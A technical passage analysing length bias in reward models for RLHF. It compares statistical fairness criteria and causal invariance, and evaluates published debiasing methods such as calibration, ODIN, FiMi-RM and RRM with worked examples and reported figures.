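That sounds close to perfect, but reward models learn from pairs, and in pairs the loss is easier to see. Draw two answers at random and plot the difference between them on a plane, with length on one axis and $U$, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, on the other. The two axes are uncorrelated and normal, so the difference is equally likely to point in any direction. One line through the origin marks the pairs that tie in helpfulness, and another marks those that tie in reward. The lines cross at an angle of $\arcsin(0.4)$, or 23.6 degrees. Helpfulness and reward disagree about which answer is better only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, so the share of misordered pairs is

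$$\frac{2 \times 23.6°}{360°} = \frac{\arcsin(0.4)}{\pi} = 13.1\%$$

All of these errors favor the shorter answer. They occur when the longer answer is better, but by less than 0.4 for each standard deviation of extra length. For example, a 450-word answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets a corrected reward of $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, while a 250-word answer with a helpfulness of 0 gets $0 + 0.2 = 0.2$, so the worse answer ranks higher. When the shorter answer is better, the correction increases the difference in reward, so the order stays correct.

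The corrected reward makes more errors as the length gap grows. It misorders 12% of pairs that differ in length by 100 words, 23% at 200 words, and 32% at 300 words.

However, the errors occur when the two answers are fairly close in helpfulness. Always keeping the better of two random answers would give an average helpfulness of 0.56. Choosing by the corrected reward gives 0.52, a loss of about 8%.

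With weaker correlations between length and helpfulness, the cost is smaller:

| Correlation of length and helpfulness | Longer answer is better | Best possible correlation of reward and helpfulness | Misordered pairs | Share of the pairs with a better longer answer that the reward gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.995 | 3.2% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.980 | 6.4% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.917 | 13.1% | 21% |

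The share of misordered pairs is roughly a third of the correlation between length and helpfulness, so halving that correlation only halves the errors. The values in the third column fall much faster. At a correlation of 0.1, a developer who looked only at that column would probably conclude that the correction had no downside.

### The same formulas in the testing debate of 1971

The requirements of 0, 0.28 and 0.57 come from putting numbers into Darlington's formulas for educational tests. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe the dispute behind the formulas. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions from a common regression line were consistently too high or too low for some group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test, and proposed that each group's share of places should match its share of successful candidates. The two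 definitions were hard to compare until Darlington expressed both as correlations.

Cleary's definition became the sufficiency formula, which gives 0.57 in the example. Thorndike's became the requirement that the score correlate with group membership as strongly as the outcome does, which gives 0.4. Darlington added the separation formula and a "starkly simple" requirement of zero correlation. For a correlation of 0.2 between culture and outcome, he plotted the correlation between score and culture that each of the four requires against the accuracy of the test. The curves for Cleary's, Thorndike's and the separation formula meet when the test is perfect and spread apart as it becomes less accurate. Sufficiency then requires a stronger correlation with culture, while separation requires a weaker one, which reaches zero when the test has no correlation with the outcome.

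Thorndike's version makes the reward depend on length just as much as helpfulness does. With $c = 0.4$, the direct length effect is $(0.4 - 0.28)/0.84 = +0.14$, so padding an answer still raises its reward. The reverse regression, which predicts helpfulness from reward and length, also gives length a coefficient of +0.14. Among answers with equal reward, the longer ones are better, so the reward that appears to favour long answers in the first regression appears to undervalue them in the second.

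Psychologists have seen this reversal in real tests. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) reports that studies often find minority students doing worse later than their test scores predict, and that some researchers conclude the tests are biased against the majority. The same tests could look biased against the minority if test scores were predicted from later performance instead. The two directions are easy to confuse. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that separation is the only formula that makes errors in estimating the outcome from the score uncorrelated with the group, but the subtraction above shows that sufficiency, not separation, has this property.

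Borsboom and colleagues argue for holding ability fixed, which is the counterpart of separation, and one of their reasons applies directly to reward models. When groups differ in average ability, a test designer can equalise predictions across groups by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. The reward model with the noisy impression does much the same when it adds a length bonus to an unbiased impression, which puts short answers at a disadvantage.

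Cole reports in *Bias in Selection* that Darlington himself rejected all four formulas. Darlington wanted the institution to state openly how much performance it would give up to admit more members of a group. If that amount is $k$, and $C$ is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, the institution should select on predictions of $Y - kC$, where $Y$ is later performance. With $k = 0$, this reduces to ordinary prediction of performance.

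With length in place of $C$ and $k = 0.4$, Darlington's target is $Q - 0.4L$, the best reward with zero correlation with length. A developer who demands zero correlation in effect decides that 100 extra words should lower an answer's score by 0.4 standard deviations of helpfulness. The reader's time doesn't justify this penalty, because helpfulness already accounts for it. The expense of generating text may justify a deliberate length penalty, but that expense is unrelated to how strongly length and quality correlate in a pool of answers.

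### What depends on the assumptions

The −0.33 and the limit of 0.917 follow from the correlations alone, so they hold for any distribution, provided that "direct length effect" means the coefficient in a linear regression. Deriving the 13% from correlations also requires an assumption about the distribution. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) gives the formula linking correlation to the ordering of pairs for all elliptical distributions, which include the normal and some with much heavier tails. Word counts are usually skewed, so a developer might have to work with the logarithm of length. If longer answers are better in 63% of pairs and the reward ranks them higher in only 50%, it must get at least 13% of pairs wrong, whatever the distribution.

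**Linearity.** The figures of 0.28 and 0.57 are less secure because they rest on zero partial correlation, which *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) treats as a weaker version of conditional independence. Unless the variables are jointly normal, a reward can have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it. For example, deducting 15 points from only the longest 1% of answers could bring a perfect reward to zero correlation. This would misorder at most 2% of pairs, but the reward would hardly count as debiased. The relation between length and helpfulness may also be curved. If medium-length answers are best, the correlation can be zero even though length strongly predicts quality. A perfect reward would then pass a correlation test, but full independence would still require distorting it.

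Length is the only surface feature in the example. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on a feature as its coefficient in a regression on all the surface features under study, and they describe several prominent debiasing methods as subtracting that coefficient times the feature. (Helpfulness is not in this regression, so the coefficient is not $b$.) The subtraction makes the reward uncorrelated with length when length is the only feature, but generally not when there are two. For example, if length and the use of bullet points have a correlation of 0.5, and their coefficients are 0.3 and 0.2, then subtracting $0.3L$ leaves a covariance of 0.1 between reward and length.

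A length penalty can also have unintended effects when length is correlated with other features. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them to be at fault. After controlling for model and prompt, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would favour siding with the person.

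All the correlations in the example are among answers to the same prompt, and a correction fitted to answers from many prompts may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration method of Huang and colleagues to five reward models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative afterwards for all four of the leading models in the group. In the example, a negative correlation would mean a direct length effect below −0.33.

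**Known helpfulness.** Estimating $b$ by regression requires $Q$. If the developer uses noisy ratings instead, the regression attributes some of the helpfulness that the ratings miss to length, and $b$ comes out too high. The example also takes the correlation of 0.4 as given, but in a real data set it may depend as much on how the developer collected the answers as on what readers find helpful.

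## Choosing a criterion from how the data arose

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) lets a developer train a reward model to satisfy demographic parity (independence), equalised odds (separation) or a causal criterion. The previous section showed how much the choice of criterion matters, but it took the 0.4 correlation between length and helpfulness as given. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues ask where such a correlation comes from. They start from a single causal requirement and show that the statistical criterion it implies depends on how the data arose.

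### Counterfactual invariance

Suppose a predictor $f$ takes a text $X$ and predicts a label $Y$, and a feature $Z$ of the text should not influence the prediction. Write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had intervened. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For a reward model, $Z$ is length. Suppose the writer of a 150-word answer had had room for 400 words. The extra room would change some things, such as the number of examples and caveats, but not others, such as the writer's grasp of the subject. An invariant reward gives both versions the same score.

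Ordinary data sets contain only one of the two versions. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the text into three parts by what causes what:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part that $Z$ does not affect. For length, this might include whether the central claim is correct.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$, the part that does not affect the label, such as filler phrases.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, the part that $Z$ affects and that in turn affects the label, such as a worked example that there was only room for in the longer version.

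A predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the first part, called the length-free part below. We can derive a test from the causal relations between the parts without locating them in an actual text.

### Which criterion follows from which graph

The text can cause the label, as when shoppers vote on whether a product review was helpful, or the label can cause the text, as when a film-goer writes a review to explain a star rating they have already chosen.

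In both cases $Z$ and $Y$ can also be associated without either causing the other. They may have a common cause (confounding), or only some combinations of them may enter the data set (selection). If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many while most romantic comedies do, genre will predict the rating. Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* if, given $Z$ and the length-free part of the text, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. This condition rules out useful content that comes with length.

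They prove that an invariant predictor must satisfy the following:

1. If the text causes the label and the association comes from confounding, $f(X) \perp Z$, which is independence.
2. If the text causes the label and the association comes from selection and is purely spurious, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, which is separation.
3. If the label causes the text, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ again.

In the first case, length and the length-free part both influence the label but are otherwise unconnected, so they are independent across all texts. They become dependent when the label is held fixed. If annotators favour both accuracy and length, a short answer that won was probably accurate, so short winning answers are more accurate on average than long ones. An invariant reward would score the short ones higher and so violate separation.

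In the third case, the length-free part is connected to $Z$ only through the label, so holding the label fixed removes the connection. Selection on length and label similarly connects length to the label, and through it to the text that caused the label.

Separation here holds the *label* fixed, whereas the earlier sections held true helpfulness fixed. These conditions can differ a lot when the label is coarse. Suppose an annotator correctly marks the more helpful half of the answers in the previous section's pool as good. Among those good answers, helpfulness and length still have a correlation of about 0.25, so a perfect reward would fail separation given the label.

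### What the wrong condition does

Independence and separation usually conflict, so a developer has to pick one. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong one may not make a predictor invariant, or may discard more information than necessary.

They tested this by training a small language model on Amazon reviews. They penalised differences between the distributions of its predictions at different values of $Z$, either overall (for independence) or within each label (for separation). In the first experiment, the label was the review's score, and they altered the words "the" and "a" according to a random binary $Z$ that agreed with the label in 30% of reviews. Reviewers write the text to explain their score, so the theorem implies separation. When the researchers switched the altered words, the separation penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8%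 at best for the independence penalty. A strong independence penalty also made the predictions less accurate.

A second experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as the unwanted feature, and swapped positive and negative adjectives. The independence penalty made predictions of helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, less sensitive to the swap. But when the task was to predict whether the product was clothing, where the label causes the text, the penalty made predictions more sensitive than no penalty did.

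The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. The researchers trained models on data where the two agreed in 30% of reviews, then tested them on data where they agreed in up to 80%. With no penalty, the model for helpfulness votes did worse than chance at 80%. Models with the matching penalty were more stable, though somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. Reward models face a similar change, because the policy being trained will write answers that differ from those the annotators compared.

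### Preference data, one source at a time

Annotators read two answers and then choose, so the text causes the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, accordingly treat the prompt and answers as a medical trial treats a drug, with the preference label as the outcome. Wang and colleagues add an arrow from length straight to the label, to represent annotators' bias, and derive independence from the resulting graph. (They also try a variant that imposes it separately on chosen and rejected answers.)

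Length can be treated as a cause, even though anyone can compute it from the finished text, if it stands for the length the writer aimed at or for a limit on output. Veitch and colleagues address the same difficulty with negation words by treating them as a sign of the writer's intention to negate.

Independence is therefore the default for preference data, but whether it is right depends on which of the four mechanisms from the first section produced the correlation.

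The default criterion fits best when the link between length and the label comes from **annotators' taste for length**. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) treat this kind of case as measurement error. In their example, race affects whether the police report and prosecute a crime but not whether someone commits it. They prove that under such conditions a predictor is counterfactually invariant to group membership if and only if it satisfies independence. This is unsurprising for length because, if taste is the only link between length and the label, true helpfulness does not depend on length and a perfect reward satisfies independence anyway.

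An experiment on census data tested the theory with a simulated group and a purely spurious association. The invariant predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased labels (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased labels (82.0% against 80.3%). We should likewise expect a reward model that ignores annotators' taste to lose accuracy on their labels.

**Data selection** can imply separation or sufficiency, depending on when it happens. In Singhal and colleagues' data set without annotators, the instructions to the language model fixed each label before the text existed, so the theorem implies separation.

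Filtering after annotation can have the same result. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) used a collection of 700,000 pairs from which the compilers had removed pairs with similar scores, because the labels on such pairs were more likely to be wrong. If such scores come from a judge that favours length, the gap will be wide more often when the longer answer wins, so the filter will keep more of those pairs.

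Suppose the longer answer wins half of all pairs, and the filter keeps every pair it wins and half of those it loses. The longer answer then wins two thirds of the remaining pairs. A reward model that ignores length and picks the winner 80% of the time, whichever answer is longer, will prefer the longer answer in 60% of these pairs. Independence requires 50%, so enforcing it would add a length penalty to a reward that had no length bias, whereas enforcing separation would leave the reward unchanged.

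A developer might instead screen answers before any annotator sees them. If the screen favours length, short answers pass only when they are otherwise good, so length predicts lower quality among the answers that pass. Anthis and Veitch call this selection on predictors and link it to sufficiency, because length adds nothing to a prediction of the label once the relevant content is known. This reasoning requires a reward that captures all the relevant content. A constant reward is invariant to length but fails sufficiency, and the noisy reward in the previous section needed a length bonus to satisfy it.

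In the census experiment, Anthis and Veitch created one data set for each of their three cases. The invariant predictor's gap between groups was at most 0.4 percentage points on the criterion that matched the case, and at least 7.9 points on each of the other criteria.

**Prompts that call for long answers** introduce a common cause of length and the preference label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive long technical answers and also prefer detail. The expert's background then influences the content and length of the answers, as well as the label. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes much of this confounding.

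Common causes can also operate within a prompt. If a stronger language model writes answers that are both longer and more accurate, the length-free part is correlated with length. Veitch and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their theory, because the theorem assumes that the two are independent. They note that the method discards too much when this assumption fails.

Suppose the correlation of 0.4 in the previous section's pool comes entirely from the writers' skill, so that lengthening any given answer would leave its helpfulness unchanged. A reward equal to helpfulness is then counterfactually invariant, and it correlates with length at 0.4. Enforcing the statistical criterion by subtracting $0.4L$ makes the reward independent of length but no longer invariant. Lengthening the same answer by one standard deviation now lowers its reward by 0.4, which is the kind of sensitivity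 to length that the criterion was supposed to remove.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates data in which a hidden variable raises both content quality and length, but preferences depend only on content. The reward model receives length and a noisy measure of content. Ordinary training gives length a positive weight, so padding a response raises its reward. After a statistical adjustment for length, the weight is close to zero. A reward that used only the noisy measure of content would still correlate with length, because the hidden variable raises both.

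### When the extra length is what helps

The remaining mechanism, **useful content**, is the hardest for counterfactual invariance to handle. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Such detail belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which an invariant predictor may not use. They prove that if the association is purely spurious and some technical conditions hold, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance when the association changes. This does not hold in general, because the invariant predictor ignores $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ even if that content stays useful under every such change.

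This is a serious drawback for length, because the number of steps a writer can explain, and the caveats and sources they can include, depend on how much room they have. A fully invariant reward would have to score a two-sentence version of the lawyers' transaction checklist as highly as the complete chart.

In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that, for discrete variables, the only invariant functions in almost all causal models are those that depend only on variables $Z$ does not affect. If $Z$ affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. Length does not affect the prompt, but a reward that depended on the prompt alone would give every answer to a given prompt the same score, so a policy could learn nothing from it.

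Full invariance to length is therefore too strict when length is partly informative. The reward model should satisfy a narrower criterion, invariance to padding, which means that extra words that don't help the reader should not change the score. This amounts to a direct length effect of zero, or separation with true helpfulness held fixed. A reward that tracks helpfulness satisfies this criterion whether the helpfulness comes from the writer's skill or from content that required more words.

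Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, take this selective approach to race and gender in prompts. They labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail changes what a correct answer requires, following a policy they developed with domain experts. They trained for invariance only on the pairs where the detail makes no such difference. The equivalent for length would be a label for whether the extra words help, which is itself a judgement of helpfulness.

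Preference labels alone may not be enough to make that judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. As a result, the data contain few comparisons that show which quality annotators valued.

They demonstrated the problem with two other features, truthfulness and instruction-following, using labels computed from a weighted sum of both. As the correlation between the features in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, and it was already down to 59.7% at a training correlation of 0.6, close to the actual 0.63 in the data set they used. A developer who tests a reward model only on data like its training set could easily miss the problem.

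### Independence does not guarantee invariance

Veitch and colleagues (2021) prove that an invariant predictor satisfies the criterion, but a predictor can satisfy it without being invariant. Eisenstein, who also worked on that paper, shows a similar gap between features and labels in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), a response to a proposal that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

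His toy language has sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", made up of a food, a verb phrase and an adjective, with sentiment as the label. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The food then predicts the label, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence would leave its sentiment unchanged. Suppose also that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. The word "isn't" then doesn't predict the label by itself, but inserting it reverses a sentence's sentiment.

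Length may predict preference only because of how the pairs were collected. Or it may show no overall correlation with preference while mattering on every prompt, if people prefer detailed responses on half the prompts and brief ones on the other half. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the task. He also calls the direction of causation between text and label "somewhat vexed", since one can often argue that the writer had the label in mind.

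Fawkes and Evans make the corresponding objection about predictors. Consider a reward model that gives high scores to half of the short answers and half of the long ones, so its scores are independent of length. Every answer might keep its score if its length changed. Alternatively, half of the answers might score high only when short and the other half only when long, in which case changing the length would reverse every score. The observed data are identical in both cases. More generally, no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often a prediction would stay the same if $Z$ changed.

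This affects how to read common evidence of debiasing. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests causal invariance by plotting average reward against length for the chosen answers to mathematics problems. The standard reward models' scores fluctuate and tend to fall for longer answers, while the new method's scores are more stable. A stable average is encouraging, but opposite length effects that cancel out could also produce it.

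Veitch and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accept that the gap is a basic limit of observational data, but reply that the independence condition is in some sense the closest available proxy for invariance. Their experiments partly support this, since the matching penalty did reduce sensitivity to altered words. The penalty may still work in practice, even though Fawkes and Evans show that it cannot guarantee invariance.

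The reply is also weaker for length than for most features, because a developer can have an answer rewritten at another length and score both versions. Reber, Veitch and colleagues tried this on a sentiment classifier whose scores shouldn't depend on length. As they made the long reviews in the test data increasingly positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing length effect, but their method of rewriting each review twice still showed an effect near zero. *DynaCF* (2026) uses rewrites while training reward models. It removes verbosity and similar surface features from the chosen answer, keeps the content, and measures how much the answer's score lead over the rejected one changes.

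The rewrite method of Reber and colleagues assumes that the rewriter's unwanted edits do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and drop them when asked to shorten it, and a second rewrite would not cancel that difference. Still, a rewrite with the same content tests directly whether the reward model rewards padding, which a correlation computed from existing answers cannot do.

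### Causal assumptions inside two methods

The RRM method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues separates what annotators respond to into a contextual signal, which depends on how well an answer fits its prompt, and a context-free artifact, which depends on the answers alone. They count length and formatting as artifacts and want the reward to depend only on the signal. They prove that ordinary preference data cannot always show whether the artifact influences the label, because both hypotheses fit the data equally well when signal and artifact are perfectly correlated.

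To remedy this, they add pairs that contain answers to other prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and they label two answers written for other prompts as a tie. Long and short answers win about equally often in the added pairs. After discarding the added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges well, they train on 2.4 million pairs, including the original 700,000.

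Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained on the new model's preferences wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

The division suits partly informative length because it counts length that the prompt calls for as signal. But it cannot separate an annotator's general taste for length from a general benefit of detail, since neither depends on the prompt. Only the original pairs compare a long and a short answer that both fit the prompt, and the longer answer won in about 60% of them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that their augmented data remove the causal link from artifact to label, but the argument covers only the added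 pairs. The link may remain in the original pairs, and the added pairs dilute it.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that each text is generated by hidden variables, only some of which depend on a known unwanted feature such as length. They train a neural network to recover both the affected and unaffected variables, with a penalty that keeps the unaffected ones independent of the feature, and then train the reward model on the unaffected ones alone. They prove that the unaffected variables can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the feature has a rich enough influence on the affected ones.

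One of the two artificial biases used to test the method linked correct answers to the phrase "Yes, you are right". Across test sets with different strengths of that link, the method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' method and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

In that test the phrase had no value for the reader, so discarding everything that was associated with it did no harm. The definition causes trouble with length because the method keeps the largest set of variables that are independent of length. It therefore drops any aspect of quality that is more common in long answers, including accuracy if better writers also write more. The proof guarantees that the method finds the variables it defines as free of bias, but not that a designer would want to discard the rest.

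When nobody has specified the unwanted feature, Ng and colleagues compare several annotators and keep only the variables that all of them respond to. This assumes that every annotator values the real qualities and that no bias is common to all of them. If every annotator likes long answers, the method cannot distinguish that preference from a real cause of helpfulness.

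## Methods that remove the correlation between reward and length

Most published methods for length debiasing estimate how the reward varies with length and remove that variation. They need only a set of scored answers, not a causal graph or a measure of quality. They differ in how much of the variation they remove and which answers they compare, and some enforce a different condition from the one their descriptions suggest.

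The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character or token:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\ell$$

Subtracting a length penalty $\alpha\ell$ from the reward brings the correlation to zero only if $\alpha$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)/\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, which depends on the reward model's scale and on the answers it scores. Huang and colleagues tried a common setting, 0.001 per character, on 33 reward models. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.293 to 0.209. For some models that strongly favoured longer answers, the penalty did not change which answer scored higher in any pair.

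### Calibration after training

Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the correction from the scores. They assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends on length alone:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. Score a large set of answers and record the length of each.
2. At each length, fit a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. Repeat the fit a few times with less weight on outliers. (Statisticians call this LOWESS.)
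3. Subtract the fitted value $\hat m(\ell)$, an estimate of the average reward at that length, from each answer's reward.

The average reward at length $\ell$ is $\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\ell] + b(\ell)$. If true quality doesn't vary with length, the first term is constant, and subtracting this average removes the bias exactly. Otherwise, the subtraction leaves $r^* - \mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\ell]$. In the worked example, this is $Q - 0.4L$, the reward that misordered 13% of pairs.

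Calibration makes the average reward equal at every length. This is stronger than zero correlation, but weaker than full independence because the spread of rewards may still vary with length. Suppose rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among short answers and 2 among long ones. Long answers are about 50 times as likely to score at least three points above the common average, so a policy trained to find high scores would still tend to write long answers.

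On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs, calibration cut the average size of the rank correlation between reward and length to 0.023. The best variant, which applied a length penalty before calibration, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. Without that penalty, accuracy fell for five of the 33 models, by about one point at worst.

The calibrated rewards also worked better for training. Huang and colleagues used them to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The length-adjusted win rate was about 9.5 points higher than with the original rewards for Llama-3-8B and 7 points higher for Gemma-2-9B.

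### Two heads

Calibration leaves the reward model as it is. An earlier method, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, builds the correction into training. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_c)+r_L(y_c)-r_Q(y_r)-r_L(y_r)\big)$$

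$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = |W_Q W_L^\top|$$

The ranking term is the usual loss applied to the sum of the two scores. The length term pushes the quality score's Pearson (linear) correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. The last term pushes the two heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards a right angle, so that the heads use different features of the network. The length head should then account for whatever length explains about the preference labels, and the developers discard it before training a policy.

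Chen and colleagues trained a reward model of this kind from Vicuna-7B, a small language model, on 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant data set. On test data, the correlation between its reward and length was −0.03, compared with 0.451 for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model. Two rank correlations also fell almost to zero, although the penalty applies only to linear correlation.

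The published loss applies the length penalty separately to the chosen and rejected answers in a batch. It therefore penalizes linear correlation between reward and length within each group, which is closer to separation given the preference label than to independence. The penalty also rarely compares two answers to the same prompt, because the answers in each group come mostly from different prompts.

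### When zero correlation hides a curve

A linear penalty can leave a strong dependence on length. Suppose that five lengths are equally common and that quality is the same at each. The reward model gives very short answers a low score and treats all the others alike:

| Length in tokens | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After subtracting the best straight line | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

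The corrected rewards have exactly zero correlation with length. Yet padding an answer from 50 to 100 tokens still raises the reward by 1.6 points, so the bias in that range is under-corrected. Beyond 100 tokens the bias is over-corrected, because each further 50 tokens now lowers the reward by 0.4 points, although the original model had no bias there.

Actual reward models can have a curve much like this one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve and trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with it:

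1. *Warm-up.* Train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. *Fitting.* Train a small neural network $f$, which receives only the length of an answer, to maximise $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$ with the reward model held fixed.
3. *Debiasing.* Train the reward model to minimise the usual ranking loss plus $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and refitting $f$, so that the curve keeps up with the changing rewards.

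Although the penalty uses a linear correlation, it can detect any curve that $f$ can represent. Write $m(\ell)$ for the average reward at length $\ell$. The covariance of $r$ with $f(\ell)$ equals the covariance of $m(\ell)$ with $f(\ell)$, so

$$\max_f |\rho(r, f(\ell))| = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(m(\ell))}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

and the best $f$ is $m$ itself, up to shift and scale. The right-hand side is zero only if the average reward is the same at every length. With a flexible, well-trained $f$, FiMi-RM therefore aims for the same condition as calibration, and it too leaves the spread of rewards free to vary.

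The method can only approximate this, because it estimates the correlation from one batch at a time. Zhao and colleagues report a batch size of 16. In 16 pairs, or 32 answers, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative, by chance, so part of the penalty comes from noise.

### What the accuracies reveal

Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and included ODIN as a baseline. Like Chen and colleagues, they report accuracy separately for pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer and pairs in which annotators chose the shorter one. We can calculate how often each reward model prefers the longer answer from these accuracies and the share of each kind of pair. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the OpenAssistant test pairs and 58% of the Anthropic ones.

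| Test data and reward model | Accuracy when annotators chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter answer | Reward model prefers the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B, ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B, ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
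| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM changes the rewards most but barely changes overall accuracy, which went from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign of success that the model is about as accurate when annotators chose the longer answer as when they chose the shorter. But separation requires these accuracies to be equal, with the preference label standing in for quality. Independence within pairs would instead require the model to prefer the longer answer half the time. For a model with 70% overall accuracy on these data, that means 67% accuracy when annotators chose the longer answer and 74% when they chose the shorter. No model in the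 table shifts that far toward shorter answers, so the training penalty and the evaluation point to different criteria.

They also argue that the lower accuracy on pairs with a longer winner doesn't mean the model has lost ability, because a model that ranked answers purely by length would get every one of those pairs right. That is a good reason to distrust the original 80.7%. But it doesn't show that the ordinary model relied on length to get right the pairs that the debiased model now gets wrong, since the longer answer may have been better in some of them.

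The ODIN model's results on the OpenAssistant data are harder to interpret. Its rewards have almost no linear or rank correlation with length, but it still gives the longer answer the higher reward in nearly three quarters of pairs.

### Correlation over which answers?

Part of the explanation may be that the correlation pools answers to many different prompts. The covariance of reward and length over such a pool has two parts:

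$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The within-prompt part measures whether longer answers to the same prompt get higher rewards. The between-prompt part measures whether prompts with longer answers on average also have higher average rewards.

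Preference data don't determine the between-prompt part, because adding a shift $s(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the shift doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty either. But it changes the pooled covariance by $\mathrm{Cov}_x(s(x), \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x])$. Two reward models can therefore predict the same preferences and have very different pooled correlations with length.

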